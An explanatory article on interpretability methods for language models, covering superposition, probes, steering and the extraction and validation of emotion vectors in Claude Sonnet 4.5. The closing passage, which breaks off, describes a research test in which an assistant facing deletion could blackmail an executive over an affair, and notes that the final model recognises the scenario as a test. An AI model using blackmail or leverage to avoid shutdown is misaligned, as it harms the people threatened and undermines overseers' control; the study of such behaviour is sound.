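# Finding, labelling and checking the parts of a language model, by hand and with AI

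## What is grouped and labelled inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computation inside it. With language models, a researcher usually picks out a part of the model's internals, writes a short description of it in ordinary language, called a label, such as "legal citations" or "sadness", and then tests whether the label is true. Increasingly, a second language model does the writing and testing, because one model can yield millions of parts. This work is needed because, as the AI company Anthropic points out, engineers know the arithmetic of a trained network exactly but still cannot see why it behaves as it does.

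### Parameters, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every input afterwards. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes an input, so they change with the input and from token to token. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a research post by the interpretability company Goodfire, likens the parameters to a program's source code and the activations to the values of its variables as it runs.

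Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. Each layer then contributes twice, first through an attention block and then through an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

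x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both blocks add to the vector rather than replacing it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this in detail. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities.

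Attention moves information between positions. To continue "the princess lost" with "her", a model needs information from the position of "princess" at the position of "lost". Attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer, carry it there. The MLP block works on each position separately, and its units are called neurons. A neuron multiplies the stream by a list of input weights, sums the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. The block multiplies the neuron's output weights by this activation and adds them to the stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

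### Directions, and what the labels belong to

A direction is a vector in the same space as the activations. Its dot product with a token's activation vector measures how strongly the direction is present on that token. To compute the dot product, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose a residual stream had only three dimensions, and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, tracked sarcasm. A token's sarcasm score is the dot product of its activation with v. A token with activation (2, 1, −1) scores high, at 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 2. A token with activation (0.5, −1, 3) scores low, at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0 × 3 = −0.5. Its large third entry has no effect because the third entry of v is 0. Real directions have thousands of entries, most of them not zero.

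A neuron is a direction along a single axis of the MLP's activation space. These axes are meaningful because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such axes, since rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore use the word "neuron" only for the MLP layers and look for directions in the residual stream.

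Most published labels describe patterns in the values a model computes, so the common phrase "the group of parameters for sarcasm" is usually a mistake. The label in the example belongs to v, a pattern that is strong on some tokens and absent on others. The researcher who found v may not know which weights produce it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by about thirty researchers, counts this among the limits of the popular methods, because directions in activations interact with the network's mechanisms, but the mechanisms themselves are in the parameters.

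Only a few methods group the parameters. In its *Paper Summary* on parameter decomposition, Goodfire describes splitting the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter model into about 10,000 simple pieces, one of which recognises the eyes of emoticons. A cruder example is the "task vector", a direction in parameter space that stands for a whole skill. It equals a model's weights after extra training on a task minus its weights before.

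### Why researchers looked beyond single neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts to label, but few neurons in language models seem to respond to just one recognisable thing. In image models many do, such as those that respond to curves. Anthropic found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and no short label describes it accurately. Polysemanticity also occurs in attention heads.

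The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction almost at right angles to the others. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature also produces small dot products with its neighbours' directions, which is called interference. Interference is a small problem when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at any moment. In one experiment, the team trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, it kept the two most important and dropped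 the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to show why sparsity matters. They represent three colours in two dimensions, with red as (1, 0), green as (−1/2, √3/2) and blue as (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red made of one-third red alone has the vector (1/3, 0). Salmon, which is full red with two-thirds each of green and blue, has the same vector, so the two can't be told apart from the vector alone. Allowing at most two colours at once removes the ambiguity, but salmon can then no longer be represented because it needs all three. For n suitably spread directions in d dimensions, they prove that the set of active features can be recovered with high probability if the expected number of active features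 is at most of order d/log n. Recovery is guaranteed for every possible combination if the number of active features is at most of order √d.

It is not settled how far this describes real language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful. Researchers have also found features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction. If the hypothesis is roughly right, however, the parts worth labelling are directions that each involve many neurons, and these directions outnumber the neurons. Researchers usually look for them with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

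### Probes, steering, ablation and the logit lens

To train a linear probe, a researcher starts with inputs that someone has already sorted into categories, such as sarcastic and sincere. The researcher records the model's activations on each input and fits a direction whose dot product with an activation predicts the category, without changing the model. A good probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A probe can also sometimes learn the task from its training data instead of revealing what the activations represent. Zhang and colleagues therefore rate the causal evidence from probing as weak.

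Steering changes the activation and runs the rest of the model on the changed version. Adding 3v to the first token in the example turns (2, 1, −1) into (3.8, 3.4, −1) and raises the dot product from 2 to 5. The researcher then compares the text generated with and without the addition. Finding a workable strength takes trial and error, and if the direction overlaps with other features, adding it will change more than the labelled feature.

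Ablation instead removes a part to see what the model can no longer do. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract its share of the activation. For example, (2, 1, −1) minus 2v is (0.8, −0.6, −1), whose dot product with v is zero. To ablate a neuron, they set its activation to zero or to its average. Patching is similar, but it replaces the value with one from a different input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, activations from "the capital of Italy is" are copied into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied part carries something that differs between the two prompts. The test cannot detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Interventions like these can also put a network into states that never occurred in training, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it normally works.

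The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix before the final layer. Given an activation from a middle layer, it returns the tokens that would score highest if the model produced its output at that point. It can also take a direction and return the tokens whose scores that direction raises. For example, one neuron's output weights might raise the scores of "press", "news" and "media". The method is popular because it needs no training and no sorted data, but *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a token that leads at layer 10 may no longer rank highly by the last layer. The lens also captures only a vector's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers.

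The raw lens often returns noise in the middle layers of a model, because activations there do not line up with the vocabulary. A "tuned lens" adds a learned correction for each layer. On the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found that the tuned lens revealed the model's work on the missing word six layers earlier than the raw lens did. But Sharkey and colleagues note that a trained correction gives a less faithful picture of when the model has finished computing.

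### Decomposing, describing, validating

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps. The researcher first decomposes the network into parts, then describes what each part does, then validates the description by checking whether it predicts the network's behaviour. If the check fails, the researcher looks for a better description or a better choice of parts. Researchers can also start with the description, naming a concept in advance and searching for the part that matches it, as work on emotion vectors does.

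Each step can go wrong independently. Researchers don't agree on what decomposition should find, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively adopted "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron". Descriptions can easily be wrong, because people can find a plausible theme in the inputs that most strongly activate even an arbitrarily chosen direction. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

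### Three claims that one label can make

The label "business" on a feature may mean that business text activates the feature, that the feature makes business words more likely in the output when it is active, or that the model relies on the feature to work something out about business. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true of a feature when the others are false.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mostly on sentences about finance and competition. Amplifying it makes the model produce words about war. Both facts are needed to see that the feature promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Other features have no simple description in terms of their inputs. For example, *Automatically Interpreting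 Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one that makes a model output words about reputation.

Such mismatches appear to be common. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used an AI agent to describe both sides of 250 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2, a small Google model, and kept the 215 for which both descriptions passed their tests. In 70.7% of these, the two sides did not express the same concept. Most mismatches were shifts to something related. For instance, a feature active on "tourism" promoted Malibu and Kauai. For a smaller group, 7% of the total, the team could not establish a connection. One such feature responded to "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". The 70.7% figure depends on a strict standard. The team counted a feature active on game mechanics that promoted "balance" and "nerf" as a shift, but another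 reader might have called the two sides equivalent.

The third claim, about use, is the hardest to support. Amplifying a feature shows what it can do at a strength the researcher has chosen, which may be far from its strength in normal running. *MicroLens* (2026) shows that a direction's effect on the output can differ greatly from its role in the model's computation. It compares the logit-lens direction for a word, which pushes the word straight into the output, with a "J-lens" direction, which later layers usually turn into the word. Through layer 12 the two are nearly perpendicular. The logit-lens direction could force a different country's capital as the answer for 90% of items from layer 7 onward, while the J-lens direction reached that rate only from layer 28. The J-lens direction did better when the experiment swapped the entity that a question was about, so that the model had to look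 up a new answer. It succeeded on 73% and 45% of pairs in two fact-lookup tasks, against 2% and 16% for the logit-lens direction. On antonyms and translation, neither direction succeeded more than 7% of the time, but copying over the whole activation for the new word worked in 80 to 88% of cases, so the model was using information about the word that neither direction had captured.

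## Extracting a direction for a named emotion

To find a direction for a concept they can already name, researchers can collect text that expresses the concept, record the model's activations on it, and subtract the activations on other text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and called the resulting directions emotion vectors. A vector for "sad" represents the concept of sadness, and the team stresses that finding one does not imply that the model feels anything.

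### The recipe

The word list includes "happy", "sad", "calm" and "desperate". Its length matters because the recipe defines each emotion by contrast with the others. If the list contained only "sad" and "happy", the sad vector would be the happy vector reversed.

Sonnet 4.5 itself wrote the stories, producing 12 one-paragraph stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. Every emotion got the same topics so that the vector for sadness would not also represent a topic common in sad stories, such as funerals. The prompt also forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, because otherwise the vector might only detect the word "sad". The model had to convey the emotion through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and situation instead. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) quotes the rule in full.

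These safeguards work only if the model writing the stories follows the prompt. To check this, Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of 30 emotions. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of the same size and judged 300 of the stories. All but two clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used the banned word. When another researcher gave the prompt to Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller, weaker open model, 493 of the 1,300 texts were unusable, nearly all because they named the emotion.

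The team then recorded the residual stream on every story and averaged it over the story's tokens, starting with the 50th. The emotion should be apparent by then, while earlier tokens may only set the scene. Averaging over many tokens also dilutes anything specific to a single word.

Averaging these story activations for one emotion gives a vector that also reflects what all the stories have in common, such as being short English fiction. To remove that shared part, the team subtracted the mean across all the emotions.

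Some unwanted variation survives the subtraction because it differs from one emotion's stories to the next. To find it, the team ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A direction that varies a lot in neutral text probably has little to do with emotion. The team took enough components to cover 50% of the neutral variance and projected them out of every emotion vector, using the same subtraction as in ablation. For a component p of length 1:

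v_new = v − (v · p) p

The last choice is which layer to take the vectors from. Most of the published results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The vectors there reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to produce, while those in early layers mostly reflect the emotional tone of the current words.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the list has three emotions. The mean activations are (3, 1, 2) on sad stories, (1, 3, 2) on happy ones and (2, 2, 5) on calm ones. The mean of the three is (2, 2, 3), so the sad vector is

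(3, 1, 2) − (2, 2, 3) = (1, −1, −1).

Suppose also that the third number tracks sentence length, so neutral text varies mainly along (0, 0, 1), and that the calm stories happened to have long sentences. Projecting out the sentence-length axis leaves (1, −1, 0).

The model reads a new passage and produces the activation (4, 1, 7). The passage's score is the dot product of this activation with the sad vector scaled to length 1. The corrected vector gives (4 − 1)/√2, or about +2.12. The uncorrected one gives (4 − 1 − 7)/√3, or about −2.31, so a sad passage in long sentences would have scored as the opposite of sad.

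The projection can also remove too much. The calm vector in this example is (0, 0, 2), which lies entirely on the nuisance axis, so the projection removes all of it. In a real model, with thousands of dimensions, the loss is partial. Hollowell applied the recipe to Gemma 2 27B and found that the projection removed 18% of the variance in the vectors. The correlation between the main axis of the vectors and human ratings of pleasantness rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.72.

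Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, compared vectors with and without the projection in two small Qwen models, using Reddit comments that people had labelled with eight emotions. The projection made the vectors better at recognising emotions in new text and aligned them more closely with the contrast between positive and negative sentiment. It did not consistently improve classifiers that predicted sentiment from the emotion scores. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings hold without the projection, which mostly reduced fluctuations from token to token. The projection therefore seems useful but not essential.

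### The geometry of the 171 vectors

Researchers compare two vectors using cosine similarity, the dot product after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In the example, the raw means for sad and happy have a similarity of 0.71, because both contain the shared part. The similarity falls to −0.33 after the subtraction and to −1 after the projection.

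In Sonnet 4.5, similar emotions have similar vectors. The vector for fear is close to the one for anxiety, and the vector for sadness is close to the one for grief, while the vectors for joy and sadness have negative similarity. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. One cluster contains joy, excitement and elation; another contains sadness, grief and melancholy; and a third contains anger, hostility and frustration.

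The team also applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors. The first component accounts for about a quarter of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, a dimension psychologists call valence. The second accounts for about 15% and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones, which is roughly arousal, the intensity of an emotion. Psychologists often use these two axes to map human emotions. In an older psychological study, people had rated 45 of the same words for pleasure and arousal. The first component correlates with the pleasure ratings at r = 0.81, and the second with the arousal ratings at r = 0.66.

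Valence has replicated well. Hollowell's correlation for Gemma 2 27B was 0.72, and that model had no training as an assistant, so the structure does not require that training. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found peaks of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller open models, with only nine stories per emotion from each writer. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used labelled Reddit comments instead of stories, subtracted the mean of neutral comments, and still found valence on the first component.

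| Study | Model | Text | Emotions | Valence (r) | Arousal (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Stories by Claude | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | Stories by Claude | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | Stories by Gemma | 171 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | Stories by Gemma | 171 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
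| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Reddit comments | 27 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Each correlation in the last three rows comes from its best layer. Sun and colleagues' correlations are with the model's own ratings of the emotion words, not with human ratings.

The evidence for arousal is weaker. When van der Ben and colleagues used stories written by Apertus-8B instead of Gemma, the arousal correlation did not exceed 0.21 in either model. The result also depends on the length of the word list. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three. Arousal also settled on that component only in the later layers. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated, even though the correlation of 0.67 almost equals the original figure. Sun and colleagues could recover arousal at r = 0.87 by combining several components,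 so the vectors contain the information, but it does not reliably fall on a single component of its own.

The ten emotion families also vary somewhat with the starting point of the clustering. Hollowell ran k-means from 50 random starting points, and the groupings had an average agreement of 0.69, where 1 means identical and 0 means chance agreement. Joy, anger and fear kept stable cores, while "infatuated", "bored" and "embarrassed" moved between clusters.

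The two-thirds rule does not hold for every model. In Apertus-8B, valence was nearly absent through the first half of the layers and strong by about two thirds of the way. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked at layer 16 of 42 with the Gemma stories, and with the Apertus stories it had almost disappeared from the first component by layer 18. A researcher who had decided in advance to look only at the layer two thirds of the way through could have concluded that Gemma-4-E4B has no valence axis.

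All of this work assumes that a straight direction is a good model of an emotion. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found some curvature in the geometry of emotion representations, but straight directions approximated it well.

### Would word embeddings show the same thing?

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this geometry surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model, applied to the stories or even to the emotion words alone, might produce a similar one, and they treat the result as a sanity check. A word's embedding is fixed and reflects only which words tend to appear near it in text. If embeddings produce the same geometry, then the geometry is not evidence that the model works out what a character feels.

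Two studies have since tested this, and the authors' caution was justified. Hollowell ran the recipe on Gemma's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. The similarity between "afraid" and "scared" was already 0.96, compared with 0.99 at the layer used for the main analysis. Valence already correlated with human ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at the later layer. Arousal correlated at only 0.18, compared with 0.67, so the layers seem to produce most of that correlation.

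Barenholtz used older word embeddings that have no connection to a large language model. He averaged the vectors of all the words in each story, ignoring their order, and applied the same subtraction and projection. He did this for the usable stories from Qwen2.5-7B, which covered 12 emotions. On topics held out from the extraction, the method identified the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. The ban on emotion words evidently does not remove the vocabulary that surrounds an emotion. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife contains many words that often occur near "desperate".

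Barenholtz's result means that a tidy map of emotions, or success at sorting stories, does not establish that a vector represents more than word associations. To establish that, researchers need to change the emotional meaning of a text while keeping its words almost the same, or intervene on the vector. Barenholtz did not use Anthropic's stories or run Claude, so we can't tell from this result how much better Claude's vectors would do.

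### Other ways to get a direction

Contrasting prompts need far less text. *Do Language Models have Emotions?* (NP-Easy-Alignment, 2026), a blog post, describes a small experiment on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, using ten pairs of prompts per emotion. In a typical pair, someone has cut into a queue after the reader has waited 40 minutes, and one prompt asks for a furious inner monologue while the other asks for a calm one. The author subtracted the second prompt's activations at the last token from the first's, then averaged the differences over the ten pairs.

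Both prompts describe the same situation, so it largely cancels in the subtraction. The instruction does not cancel, and in this pair it contains the words "fury and indignation", which Anthropic's story prompt would have ruled out. The choice of opposite also affects the result. In the three-dimensional example, sad minus happy is (2, −2, 0), which happens to have no component along the nuisance axis, while sad minus calm is (1, −1, −3), which lies mostly along that axis. Anthropic's recipe avoids relying on a single opposite by subtracting the average of 171 emotions.

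Writing pairs by hand is slow when there are many concepts. An automated pipeline for "persona vectors", published in 2025, starts from a short description of a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. A language model turns the description into contrasting instructions, and the vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations on replies that show the trait and on replies that don't. Extracting a direction for a new trait then takes little work, but if the language model misreads the description, the vector will reflect that error.

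Another choice is whether to record the model's activations while it reads emotional text or while it writes it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that vectors from writing were further apart than vectors from reading in all seven comparisons. The average similarity between vectors for different emotions was 0.34 for writing in one small model, and 0.60 to 0.67 for reading across the models tested. Greater separation makes the emotions easier to tell apart, but it does not prove the vectors are more accurate.

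Details of the extraction procedure can matter more than the choice of model. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, applied one fixed procedure to 21 emotions in several families of small models. In the five families with well-developed representations, the pattern of similarities between emotions correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 between families. Jeong then varied eight settings of a writing-based procedure, including the number of prompts, the token position, the layer and the method of centring. The correlation fell to between 0.02 and 0.03 in both models tested. Two studies may therefore extract different "sadness" vectors because their procedures differ, not because their models do.

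Researchers can also train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the emotion from the activations. Sofroniew and colleagues did this to look for a lasting representation of a speaker's emotion, present even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They trained the probe on dialogues with 15 emotions, so chance accuracy was 7%. On held-out dialogues, it was right 71 to 83% of the time in four of the five conditions, and 39% of the time in the fifth, where the speaker discussed a neutral topic. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little discernible emotional content. The team suspects that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues, a common risk with probes. A difference of means involves no fitting. The comparison is not quite fair to classifiers, however, because the lasting representation this one was meant to find may not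 exist in that form.

The dialogues were more useful with the original subtraction. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, but the emotions were arranged in much the same way within each. The vectors from stories were closer to those for the current speaker. Whether the speaker was the human or the AI assistant made little difference. A label such as "sad" therefore covers at least two directions in the model, one for the current speaker's sadness and one for the other party's.

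### From a direction to neurons and attention heads

None of these methods identifies which parts of the network produce the direction. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) traces six emotions to particular neurons and attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

The team began with 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, all described without emotion words. It told the model to reply to each version in each of the six emotions, such as anger or sadness. For each scenario and outcome, it then subtracted the mean activation across the six runs from each run's activation. This is a tighter control than Anthropic's shared topics, because the described events are identical in every run. But the instruction itself names the emotion ("Always reply in anger"), so the team goes too far when it argues, in the ICML summary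 of *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, that any remaining difference must come from the model's emotion mechanism. The vectors for the six emotions were already perfectly separable at the first layer, and they may partly reflect the emotion word in the instruction.

An MLP neuron's contribution to an emotion is the dot product of its output weights with the emotion vector, multiplied by its activation. Suppose a neuron has output weights (1, −1, 4) and an activation of 3. The unit sad vector from the example is (0.71, −0.71, 0), so the dot product is 1.41 and the contribution is about 4.24. The large third weight adds nothing because the third entry of the sad vector is zero. Wang and colleagues averaged the contributions over many replies and ranked the neurons in each layer. They could not calculate an attention head's contribution this directly, so they switched off one head at a time and measured how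 far the emotion score fell.

A few neurons and attention heads account for most of the emotion score. Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer lowered the score sharply, and switching off 128 lowered it only a little more. Attention heads showed a similar pattern, while switching off random units had almost no effect. Because the team had selected these neurons for their contribution to the score, the drop confirms that they produce the direction but is only weak evidence of how they affect the text the model writes.

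The team then assembled a "circuit" for each emotion. It nudged the output of each attention and MLP block in turn, measured how far the model's final state moved towards the emotion, and gave the more influential blocks more units in the circuit. Circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (average overlap 0.06) but many attention heads (0.45).

To test the circuits on generated text, the researchers removed the emotion instruction and shifted the chosen units' activations by the amount the instruction had typically shifted them. GPT-4o-mini, with manual checks, judged that 99.65% of the replies expressed the intended emotion. Adding the emotion vector to the residual stream succeeded in 91.22% of cases, and most of the failures were in surprise, where it succeeded in only 68%. Asking for the emotion succeeded in 98.96%. The circuit intervention may have outperformed the vector partly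 because it was applied to every layer, while the vector was applied to only ten.

The simpler intervention was also much less reliable in another model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the vectors for happiness and surprise worked more than 92% of the time, but adding those for anger, sadness, fear and disgust worked less than 5% of the time. Asking the model for the same emotions worked at least 84% of the time, so it could express them. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model harder to steer towards negative emotions, but they did not test this.

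## Checking that the direction means what its name says

The extraction recipe returns a vector for every word on its list, whether or not the model represents that emotion. Each vector takes its name from the prompt used to generate the stories, so the name is at first only a guess about what the vector tracks. Sofroniew and colleagues tested these guesses in several ways on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other researchers have since repeated some of the tests on open models.

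### Top examples and promoted words

The easiest check is to run the model on text that wasn't used to extract the vector and read the passages that score highest on it. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with public documents and chat logs, and report that the top passages illustrate the emotion each vector is named for. The vectors are therefore unlikely to detect only quirks of the synthetic stories.

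Hollowell repeated the check on Gemma 2 27B with 47,274 documents and looked at the token where each vector peaked. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Many of the numerals came from anonymised names in chat logs, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". The passages around the peaks usually suited the emotion, but most of those for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked high for both. Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure, and they peaked on such uninformative tokens 66% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors. Much of the problem therefore comes from looking only at extreme scores, which would produce odd peaks for almost any direction.

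Top examples also fail to distinguish vectors with similar labels. The top-20 lists for sixteen fear-related vectors had 320 entries in total but only 72 different peaks, and the lists for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 entries. The test can therefore support the label "fear", but it can't show whether "frightened" or "scared" fits a vector better.

The logit lens shows which words a vector promotes directly. In Claude, the "desperate" vector promoted "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector promoted "grief", "tears" and "lonely". But a vector that only made the word "sad" more likely would also pass this test. A failure is just as hard to interpret, because the result depends on the layer. In Gemma, the median rank of an emotion's own word was about 23,700 out of 256,000 tokens at layer 22 and about 5,400 at layer 23.

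A second set of vectors in Claude shows how the lens can mislead. Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to find how Claude represents an emotion that a speaker feels but hides. They generated dialogues with such speakers, for example a man who is desperate after losing a promotion but discusses it calmly, and extracted a vector for each hidden emotion. For negative emotions, the lens returned words for that emotion, so with the lens alone the team would probably have kept the original label. But the top examples for hidden anger were people saying things like "I am not angry". When the team added the vector for hidden fear, a character who had received a death threat replied, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man. I'm not afraid of anything." The team concluded that these vectors represent the denial of an emotion and renamed them "emotion deflection" vectors.

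### Emotions that the text implies but does not name

For a harder test, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 messages that each imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user has been out of work for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. The team recorded activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model's reply. The vector for the implied emotion generally scored high. The "loving" vector was active on all 12 messages, which the team attributes to the model preparing a caring reply.

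This result has replicated only partly. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* applied the recipe to the small open model Llama 3.1 8B and counts 9 of the 12 scenarios as successes. In Gemma, Hollowell found that the top-scoring vector was wrong in all 12, because some vectors scored high in every scenario. When Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score across the scenarios, the right emotion was among the top 15 every time. Hollowell does not count this as a success, because the correction came after the first analysis had failed. The Gemma test was also harder, since it used the last token of the user's message, where the signal is weaker in Claude too.

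Even a perfect score would leave open the possibility, raised by Barenholtz's experiment, that the vectors only track word associations.

### Changing only a number

To rule out word associations, a test has to keep the wording the same while changing the meaning. One of the team's templates was "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X ranged from a safe to a dangerous dose. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a summary by a Stanford neuroscience group, reports that the representation of fear grew stronger as the dose became unsafe. The Llama reproduction passed 19 of 24 checks on one measure of this effect and 20 of 24 on another.

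In a second template, a cheerful user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two versions. In later layers, the "terrified" vector scored higher for the larger dose, even on the user's own words. The user is not terrified, so the score must reflect the model's assessment of the situation.

In early layers, the vector for an emotion was active on the emotion word whether the user claimed to feel the emotion or denied it. By the late layers, its score had dropped to nearly zero when the user denied the emotion. Another pair of prompts described a couple whose marriage had been going either well or badly. Both prompts then gave the same sentence about the couple's anniversary party, and the late layers still differed between the two prompts on that sentence.

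These are the best of the tests that only read the model's activations, because a list of associated words could not produce the results. But they do not show that "terrified" is the right name, since activation along a vector for danger would also rise with the dose. The title of *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises this kind of alternative. The tests also do not show that the model uses the vector for anything; showing that requires an intervention.

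### Steering the model's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues measure steering strength relative to the average length of the residual stream vector at a layer. If that length is 100, a strength of 0.05 adds a vector of length 5, and a strength of 0.5 adds one of length 50.

They first steered the model as it completed "He feels". Each vector made its own emotion word more likely and other emotion words less likely. They also steered it as it answered "What just happened?" The model said that the conversation had only just begun, sometimes in a tone that suited the emotion. It did not describe a lost ring or a cancelled party, as it might have if the vectors had stored events from the stories.

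To measure the model's preferences, the team next listed 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between each pair in both orders. They converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded the activation of the emotion vectors on the words describing it. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with Elo score at r = 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at r = −0.74.

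These correlations could arise even if the vectors had no effect on the choice. The team therefore split the activities in half and added a vector to the descriptions in one half. At strength 0.5, "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been winning half its comparisons would then win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85).

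One weakness of this experiment is that it used a strength of 0.5. When the team asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while adding "blissful" at 0.3, the model called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the model no longer mentioned fraud and talked about making someone's day brighter. Some of the change in Elo may therefore come from the model losing track of the activity.

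The experiment is also better evidence about pleasantness than about particular emotions. How well a vector's activation predicted preference depended largely on how pleasant a language model rated the emotion (r = 0.76). Making an activity look "blissful" or "cheerful" may raise preference for it mainly because both emotions are pleasant.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the steering effect had the opposite sign. Vectors that were more active on preferred activities made an activity less preferred when added. This confirms that the vectors affect the choice, but it contradicts the effect expected of a vector that means "blissful". *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* is too generous in treating the very strong correlation (0.962 in magnitude) as confirmation of a robust causal structure.

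### Blackmail and cheating

The most striking results come from two tests of misconduct. In the first, an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails. They show that the company will wipe Alex in seven minutes, that only the chief technology officer can stop this, and that he is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too readily identifies the scenario as a test and never blackmails anyone in it.

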